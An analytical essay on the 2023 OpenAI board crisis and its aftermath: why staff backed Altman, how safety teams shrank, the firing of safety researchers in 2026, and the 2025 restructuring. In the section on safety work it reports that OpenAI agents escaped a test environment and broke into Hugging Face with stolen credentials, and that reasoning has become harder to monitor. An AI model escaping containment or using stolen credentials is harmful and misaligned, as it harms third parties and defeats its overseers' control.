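Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was reasonable from Microsoft's point of view, since the last board had nearly destroyed a $13 billion investment without warning. But it also meant that an investor screened candidates for a body meant to restrain commerce by the investor's own commercial standards. These texts are better evidence for the investor-power reading than the job offer, and they were not public when the left essays appeared.

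### Which explanation fits best?

The four usual explanations are investor power, the staff's financial interest, loyalty to Altman and the board's poor preparation. All four predict that staff would sign a letter, so the signatures alone aren't enough to choose between them. The explanations differ in what else they predict for that week.

| Explanation | What it predicts | The fact that fits it worst |
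|---|---|---|
| Investor power | The board gives in when its main investors press it | It refused them on Sunday night |
| Staff's financial interest | Staff want their stakes to keep their value more than they want Altman | Researchers resigned on Friday, before anyone had promised to replace their equity |
| Loyalty to Altman | Staff will happily follow him anywhere | Staff later said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft |
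| Poor preparation | People who know the board's reasons support it | Murati and Sutskever knew them and signed the letter |

Loyalty is the weakest explanation for the main cause. It explains the first resignations well, but 97 per cent is a very large share of any company to be devoted to its chief executive, and that share included Murati, who had complained about him in writing a year earlier. The interviews also count against Roberts' idea of a "cult" following.

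Money explains more of the reversal, though not for everyone. Sutskever had a large stake, but according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he was not concerned about losing it that weekend. At the trial he said he had reversed himself because he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary". His account of his own motives may be self-flattering, but he had already risked the stake by voting to fire Altman.

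Another LessWrong commenter suggested a mechanism that would explain both kinds of signatory. The more colleagues say they will leave, the less a stake in OpenAI is worth to anyone who stays, so each signature gives the next person more reason to sign. The same is true of someone who cares only about the research, because a lab with no staff can't do any. Signing also carried little risk, since the letter bound nobody, and refusing would have been awkward if Altman returned. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured. In this way, a few hundred people who were loyal, worried about money, or both could have led nearly all the rest to sign.

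Without Microsoft as an investor, the staff revolt would probably have been smaller and slower, and the directors might have had time to make their case. The staff would still have had other offers. Nadella said he was worried about recruiters, and Murati texted him that OpenAI must not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI. But no rival had both a licence to OpenAI's technology and the machines to run it. Leaving would have meant starting again, probably in several places, and I.O.U.s from a new company would not have replaced the equity the staff were about to sell. The directors didn't need to keep everybody, since OpenAI could have carried on as a lab with half its researchers.

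Microsoft's offer was probably necessary for the reinstatement to happen as it did, but it worked only because the staff were willing to use it. The board's silence made them more willing, and it was the one cause the directors could have removed on their own. The Conversation described the episode as a glimpse of the "overwhelming influence" of big corporations and a few individuals, but this leaves out the several hundred employees who made most of the threats. Investors felt exposed afterwards and told Altman that they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk, according to Fortune (2025).

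### Were the staff labour or capital?

Step 3 of the left argument is that people with money at stake reversed the board's decision. This is plainly true if OpenAI's employees count as capital, since they and the investors were on the same side. If they count as labour, then workers reversed the decision with an investor's help, which fits a socialist argument much less well.

Most commentators at the time placed OpenAI's employees on the side of capital. Marcus grouped them with investors as "financially-interested stakeholders" who had pushed out the board. Ann Skeet, who studies leadership ethics, wrote that OpenAI had designed its board to remove profit interests but that its employees "may be more profit-oriented". Her article, *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional* (Skeet, 2023), otherwise defends the directors' choice.

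There are still good reasons to call the employees labour. They earned their stakes by working, and would have stopped earning new ones if they left. The stakes gave them no vote on who sat on the board. The directors feared that the employees would stop work together, which is what strikers threaten to do and what a passive shareholder with the same amount of stock could not have threatened. A larger share of the employees joined the threat than most unions could expect in a strike.

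The employees had power as workers, but their reasons to use it were largely the same as investors'. On the figures above, a new employee could expect more each year from equity than from salary, and the value of that equity depended on OpenAI's growth and on investors' willingness to buy it. A cautious board that slowed the company down would have cost employees money, as it would have cost Thrive.

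The left reading can explain this if it changes its account of how capital won. OpenAI had paid its staff in a form that gave them the same interest in a high valuation as investors, so investors did not need to overrule the board. It did so partly to compete with Google for researchers, which means that competition for skilled labour, as well as dependence on Microsoft's money, helped to defeat the board. The weakness of this account is that nobody knows how many employees would have signed without a stake to protect, though the Friday resignations suggest that some would have.

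Socialists who insist that the staff were workers face a different problem, because 97 per cent of those workers wanted the unelected directors gone. If employees had been able to vote on who ran OpenAI, they would have reinstated Altman by Monday night.

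## Did safety work lose ground after Altman returned?

OpenAI's research on controlling future, more powerful AI lost ground in the year after Altman's reinstatement. The company disbanded the team that led it, and by one former employee's count nearly half the staff working on long-term risks left. The investor-power reading predicts this kind of decline, since the new directors had seen what happened to the previous board and might hesitate to protect research that brings in no revenue. But some of the trouble began under the old board, and the people who left blamed OpenAI's executives and its race with other companies more than they blamed investors. OpenAI later hired new safety researchers and brought in outside evaluators, though in October 2026 it fired three of the people doing that work.

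### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023, four months before the ouster, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means the chips needed to train and run AI models). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to that. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

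The promise was vaguer than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had, hypothetically, doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. On the loosest interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without breaking its word. But it disbanded the team after ten months, so the team never received the larger share.

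Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the ouster, while another said it had troubled the team from the start. Both accounts could be right. The old board was in charge for the first four months of the promise, and Kahn's sources did not describe it trying to enforce the promise.

The sources said the shortage might have worsened because Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing, never went back to work after Altman's return. The failed ouster therefore hurt the team because it lost Sutskever, which could have happened without any investor asking for cuts. Kahn's sources said Mira Murati also took part in refusing the team's requests. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo against Altman, so people who distrusted Altman did not necessarily put long-term safety research first.

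### The departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

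Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theorising about how to make later ones safe. This was partly a real disagreement about method, since it is reasonable to doubt that theorising about superintelligence will help much before it exists. The approach also suited a company with products to sell, because testing a model makes it easier to release, while Superalignment's research wasn't tied to any product release.

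Even so, long-term research had some commercial value. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that researchers working on AGI safety had devised some of the best ways to stop existing chatbots from producing racist text or instructions for bioweapons. A company that cared only about revenue would have had a reason to keep some of these researchers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the ouster, so the group shrank from roughly 4 per cent of that number to 2 per cent. The count is his own estimate and leaves out people working on the safety of existing models. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

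OpenAI broke up another team that October. The AGI Readiness team had studied how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI, and its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving after more than six years. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team and left soon afterwards, testified for Musk at the 2026 trial. She told the jury that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021, according to TechCrunch, and that it later focused less on research and more on commercial products.

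The company offered Campbell's team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Without that work, she said, it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". She also worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. That worry is about the change of board, so it supports the investor-power reading more directly than her account of a shift to products does. The shift may already have been well under way before the ouster, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier.

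OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman, by contrast, testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI has to sell products to pay for safety if Altman is right, but those products compete with safety for people and computing if Campbell is.

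### Who leaves, and who can afford to speak

People who resign are usually unhappier than those who stay, so a list of resignations will make almost any company look bad. Such a list can't show how many colleagues agreed with those who left, or whether safety work would have fared better if the old board had won. Safety researchers may also leave for several reasons. Brundage, for example, wanted more time for his own research and more freedom to publish, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from AI company employees.

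But OpenAI's staff also had strong reasons to keep quiet. Under the company's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI. The ban on criticism applied "for the rest of their lives", according to reporting that Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, quoted in a letter to Altman. Employees who refused to sign would lose their equity too, Kahn reported. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

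The resulting sample is biased in both directions, since unhappy people were more likely to leave and people with a lot of equity were less likely to say why. Some of those who spoke risked losing money. In April 2025, as part of a wider campaign against the restructuring, twelve former employees asked the court to consider their arguments in Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. Most of the twelve, including Campbell and Kokotajlo, had worked on AI safety or policy.

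Specific allegations are better evidence than the number of resignations because OpenAI can check and answer them. William Saunders, who worked there for three years, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is a serious failure, but he didn't say whether it got worse after Altman's ouster.

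### Money, leadership, secrecy and the race

Thirteen insiders came closest to the left argument when they signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. Their claim is close to step 6 of the left argument, that no voluntary structure can bind capital.

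The signatories wanted companies to stop punishing critics and to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. Where no such process existed, they wanted employees to be free to warn the public. They did not ask for public ownership or limits on investors. They argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. On this view, secrecy makes the financial incentives more dangerous because outsiders cannot see what the companies are giving up to earn more.

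Saunders also cited commercial pressure, testifying that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing. He told the senators that companies across the industry had the same incentives to develop AI quickly, which was why he wanted legislation. Like several left writers, he thought replacing OpenAI's leaders would not have solved the problem.

Kokotajlo put more blame on the leaders. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in their ability to handle AGI responsibly, and told Goldman that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the ouster, though he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. He had already been thinking of resigning before November 2023, and the departure of directors he considered focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". This is the clearest case of the board's defeat leading a safety researcher to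 leave, though it confirmed doubts he already had.

He also complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Brundage also thought the limits on publishing were too tight, but he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Fortune (2024) reported that Gretchen Krueger, another policy researcher, suggested when she left in May 2024 that the company was sowing divisions among its teams.

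Brundage gave the fullest explanation of the race in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He argued that companies cut corners partly because they expect their rivals to do so and cannot check whether they have. Even a lab that wants to spend longer on testing may therefore rush, for fear that a less careful competitor will overtake it. He wrote that commercial incentives sometimes encourage safety, but that relying on them would be irresponsible for risks that are new, unlikely or hard to see.

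Left writers can accept this explanation, since competition for customers and investment is part of capitalism. But Brundage's mechanism would also apply to two government laboratories with no investors, if each feared the other and neither could inspect the other's work. If he is right, removing investors would leave much of the pressure in place.

### Safety work after the departures

Brundage's departure statement also contains evidence in OpenAI's favor. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but that he was pleased to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", and he called recent additions to its board "steps in the right direction". The new directors included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI security. Brundage had some reason to be polite, since he was still on good terms with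 OpenAI and hoped to publish another paper with it, but he had also just told its executives and directors where he thought they fell short.

Some of the best evidence that OpenAI's safety work recovered comes from the careers of the three people it fired in 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on AI safety elsewhere. Korbak came from Anthropic and helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped run its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people.

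Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper with researchers from across the industry on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can sometimes catch misbehaviour by reading it. At OpenAI, Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in its Astra models. His job shows that the company was paying for research on the problem, but also that the problem was growing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that monitorability is "trending in a negative direction". More safety research may not make models safer if they are becoming harder to supervise.

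After their dismissal, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that staff had previously been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also describes Balesni discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with directors and senior executives. He understood that they supported the work. This account is hard to reconcile with the "chilling effect" that Kokotajlo described in 2024. The culture may have improved after Kokotajlo left, or the three may have overstated how open it had been, since they were arguing that their dismissal had damaged it.

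Other evidence suggests that speaking out had become easier. All four serving OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 open letter on slowing AI development. Some of the industry's executives also signed it, which probably made signing less risky for their staff.

OpenAI also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three researchers counted this work with outside auditors among their "proudest achievements".

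None of this shows how much OpenAI spends on safety or what share of its computing goes to safety research, so it is impossible to tell whether the company replaced what Superalignment lost. But the company seems to have been more willing to support testing and investigation of the models it was building than research on superintelligence.

### The dismissals of October 2026

News of the three dismissals broke on 1 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported what Korbak and Wang said they were told. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's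 email. She said that she had been given the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details.

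The researchers disputed that the policies were clear. They wrote that OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. They also denied leaking a story about Astra to the press, and said the story had harmed their work.

More details emerged when twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages would make it harder for an employer to establish what someone had shared, so OpenAI could have been worried about more than criticism. But the setting alone does not show that the researchers shared anything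 confidential, and they deny doing so. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

On the public evidence, OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality, and Balesni's explanation remains a belief about its motives. Either way, the effect on other staff may be much the same. Employees who work with outside evaluators now know that colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the cautious response is to tell evaluators less. The researchers feared that OpenAI might also use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see.

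The lawmakers' letter gives stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the dismissals do. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of a specific safety warning, which is what left writers thought the old board had been trying to prevent. The account is second-hand and does not mention investors.

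By late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the lawmakers, who wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. The company reported that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is an easier test than catching an unknown failure, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The pause is better evidence that safety can still outweigh speed at OpenAI, since it delays the company's most valuable work. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company's servers, months after its own employees had warned about the monitoring.

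## Did investors get what they wanted from the restructuring?

Investors got the ordinary shares, with no limit on returns, that their contracts had specified. In December 2024 OpenAI also announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for the nonprofit to keep control, and it did, at least on paper, when OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Whether this counts against the investor-power reading depends partly on whether investors cared more about returns or control.

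### The plan to end nonprofit control

Within a year of the ouster, investors were attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, which included Microsoft, SoftBank and Khosla Ventures. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not moved to a for-profit structure within two years. They held notes that would convert into a little over 4 per cent of the shares, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*. If OpenAI missed the deadline, they could try to negotiate a larger stake instead of a refund.

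SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to a much larger deal in March 2025. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its co-investors would put in up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion, and the total to $20 billion, unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to the people with a claim on them. OpenAI's waterfall paid investors up to their caps and sent the rest to the nonprofit. The published condition covers who gets the profits and does not mention who appoints the directors.

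In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". This is about as close as OpenAI has come to stating the left argument itself, since its founders had set up the nonprofit board so that it would not have to consider those interests.

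The company's lawyers were blunter in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and that the money it did secure depended on "near-term structure changes". Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter, pointed out in his newsletter Obsolete that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both statements could be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even after some investors turn it down.

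But OpenAI had a reason to stress to a regulator that investors were reluctant. Having signed the contracts containing these deadlines, it could tell Bonta that blocking the restructuring would cost it billions of dollars. The contracts are good evidence that investors wanted a change, but weaker evidence that they imposed one on unwilling executives.

### Who objected

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Bonta was also investigating, and either could have tried to block the restructuring.

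Former staff objected within a day of the December announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that autumn, warned of "red flags". He worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works on the side would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". Jan Leike also criticised the plan.

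Two larger campaigns followed in April 2025. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, part of a coalition of more than 50 California organisations, petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. As precedent, they cited regulators' intervention in the 1990s when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those cases relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI.

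Former OpenAI employees, civic leaders and academics sent the other letter to both attorneys general. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. They also faulted OpenAI for never explaining how the change would serve its founding purpose, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication whose faculty director, Luigi Zingales, signed the letter.

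OpenAI treated these critics inconsistently. It emailed members of the California coalition to offer "a different kind of partnership", and it appointed Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, to a commission advising the nonprofit on its giving. Meanwhile, its lawyers told Bonta that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". By Lovely's count, they named Elon Musk nearly twenty times in 13 pages. Musk was suing to stop the same restructuring and in February had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid OpenAI called a sham. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, complained that OpenAI was now implying that his members worked with Musk. The Not for Private Gain group said it had taken no money from competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one.

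On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, credited "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The officials probably mattered most, since Jennings had started six months before the April letters and no petitioner could block the deal. But elected officials facing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars are more likely to hold out if unions, charities and the company's former staff publicly ask them to.

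### What the May reversal left out

SoftBank's finance chief responded to the news by telling an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" for the company, Lovely reported. The new plan still replaced capped returns with ordinary stock. Altman defended this in a letter to staff, arguing that caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

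The May plan also ended the mission's precedence over profit, which the 2019 operating agreement had guaranteed. A PBC's directors only have to balance the two. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the Not for Private Gain group, told Obsolete that appointing and dismissing those directors was "a far cry from" the direct control the nonprofit had. Under the plan, the nonprofit would no longer manage how OpenAI developed and released AGI.

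Whitmer also objected that shareholders would take over enforcement of the mission from the attorneys general. Lovely reported that legal scholars could find no case of anyone enforcing a PBC's public purpose. Altman had presented the PBC as the standard form for AI companies, but that offers little reassurance without a record of enforcement.

Whitmer's group had listed six safeguards in its April letter. In May it judged that the profit caps would certainly be removed and that the other five safeguards were still in danger. If OpenAI had completed the May plan unchanged, the left would have had a strong case that the reversal was for show.

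### What the attorneys general obtained

The terms improved before the deal closed on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with both the old structure and the first plan. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board, independently of the nonprofit | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
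| What directors put first | The mission | A balance of interests | The mission on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | A reported 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the Foundation's safety powers |

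The most important gain is in the row on what directors put first. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the certificate of incorporation, and the directors cannot change the mission stated there without the Foundation's written approval.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, though he may attend all PBC board meetings. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes this authority as one the committee "has and will continue to have", so the attorneys general protected an existing power instead of creating a new one. The full scope of that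 power depends on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

Nobody has settled what counts as "safety and security". A decision to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge clearly does. Not for Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing to the Superalignment team would be a harder case. Directors could treat such a promise as a safety matter, where investors' interests would not count, or as an ordinary budget decision, where they would.

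The Foundation's power over the PBC's board comes from its Class N shares, a special class of stock that nobody else owns. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with 26 per cent of the stock, so if it votes against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must vote in favour (two-thirds divided by 74 per cent). On a board of seven, investors with that many votes could remove two directors in a year, and the Foundation would then name the replacements. The Foundation's control is weaker than under the old arrangement, in which investors could remove nobody, but investors still do not control the board.

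A more serious weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The others must put the mission first as Foundation directors and balance it against profit as PBC directors, and the attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference. In May, a former employee had told Obsolete that "a supermajority of Sam loyalists" ran the nonprofit and that calling it an independent check on Altman was "a joke". The speaker was anonymous and plainly angry, but the Foundation's right to dismiss PBC directors is still a weak check if its board would mostly be dismissing its own members.

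Some of the 20 concessions required very little of OpenAI. The first term of the California agreement commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. Others restate duties the nonprofit's directors already had under Delaware law. The PBC must also publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles it will follow, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. Not for Private Gain welcomed this, but pointed out that the promise legally binds the company only if it is in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

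The terms on supervision are more useful. OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, or to a reduction in its own rights. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. The agreement can end only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. These terms don't give Bonta an automatic veto, but he would at least learn of a plan like the one from December 2024 before it took effect.

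### What investors gained

Removing the cap was worth a great deal, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because the company has not disclosed the caps. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone would have reached their cap once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in profits, and that the nonprofit would have received 2 per cent of that amount and everything above it. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old terms, but would get $260 billion with its 26 per cent of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2.02 trillion under the old terms, but would get $780 billion under the new ones. The old and new terms are worth the same to it at a total payout of about $1.3 trillion.

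In this example, investors and employees gave up some of the gains from an ordinary success in exchange for most of the gains from an extraordinary one. The caps were meant for the extraordinary case. OpenAI's founders thought AGI might produce more wealth than any company ever had, and they did not want all of it to go to shareholders. The example leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to extra shares if the stock rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares that would be. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be safer for the public.

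The officials accepted the exchange as fair to the nonprofit. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to check the deal, while Bonta, according to his agreement, relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers. The value of the nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations, from a reported $30 billion in January to more than $100 billion in a later OpenAI announcement and then $130 billion. Part of that increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, and the rest came from a larger share of the company, which investors and employees had to give up.

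Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, which was about ten times the $13 billion it had pledged by the time of the ouster. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Microsoft's old contract had excluded AGI, so including it was a large transfer from the charity to an investor, and the attorneys general did not prevent it.

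Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to ProMarket, Microsoft had not yet approved the restructuring when OpenAI announced the May plan, so OpenAI had to bargain with its biggest investor and two state governments at once.

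SoftBank's condition worked as written. It reportedly approved the rest of its investment a few days before the deal closed, subject to completion (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025). On 26 December 2025, days before the deadline, it paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put its stake at about 11 per cent. It then committed another $30 billion in 2026 (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank is unlikely to have committed more money if it thought the attorneys general had ruined the deal.

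Ordinary shares are also much easier to sell to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, given how much capital it would need. A listing would let early investors and employees sell their shares without waiting for another tender offer.

### "Impermissible", or a substantial improvement?

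Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, rejected the deal outright. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, co-president Robert Weissman argued that the company had been running the nonprofit since November 2023. He saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had exercised control in those two years. He expected the Foundation to behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work but never contradicting OpenAI's business interests. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the Foundation and give its assets to other charities.

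Weissman's argument is about effective control, so listing legal rights does not rebut it, but his evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He cited the hurried release of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, and its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Both suggest that the board tolerates a lot, but a board can also persuade executives in private, and outsiders would see little sign of it.

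Weissman's account of who benefits fits poorly with the investor-power reading. He feared that the Foundation would always vote its shares with OpenAI's management, "further buffering management from shareholder pressure". On this view, Altman and the other executives won at the expense of the public and possibly of investors too. Not for Private Gain raised the same possibility. It noted that if most of the Foundation's directors were really loyal to the PBC, their right to appoint the board would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's bid. Some apparent public victories over capital may therefore have suited Altman.

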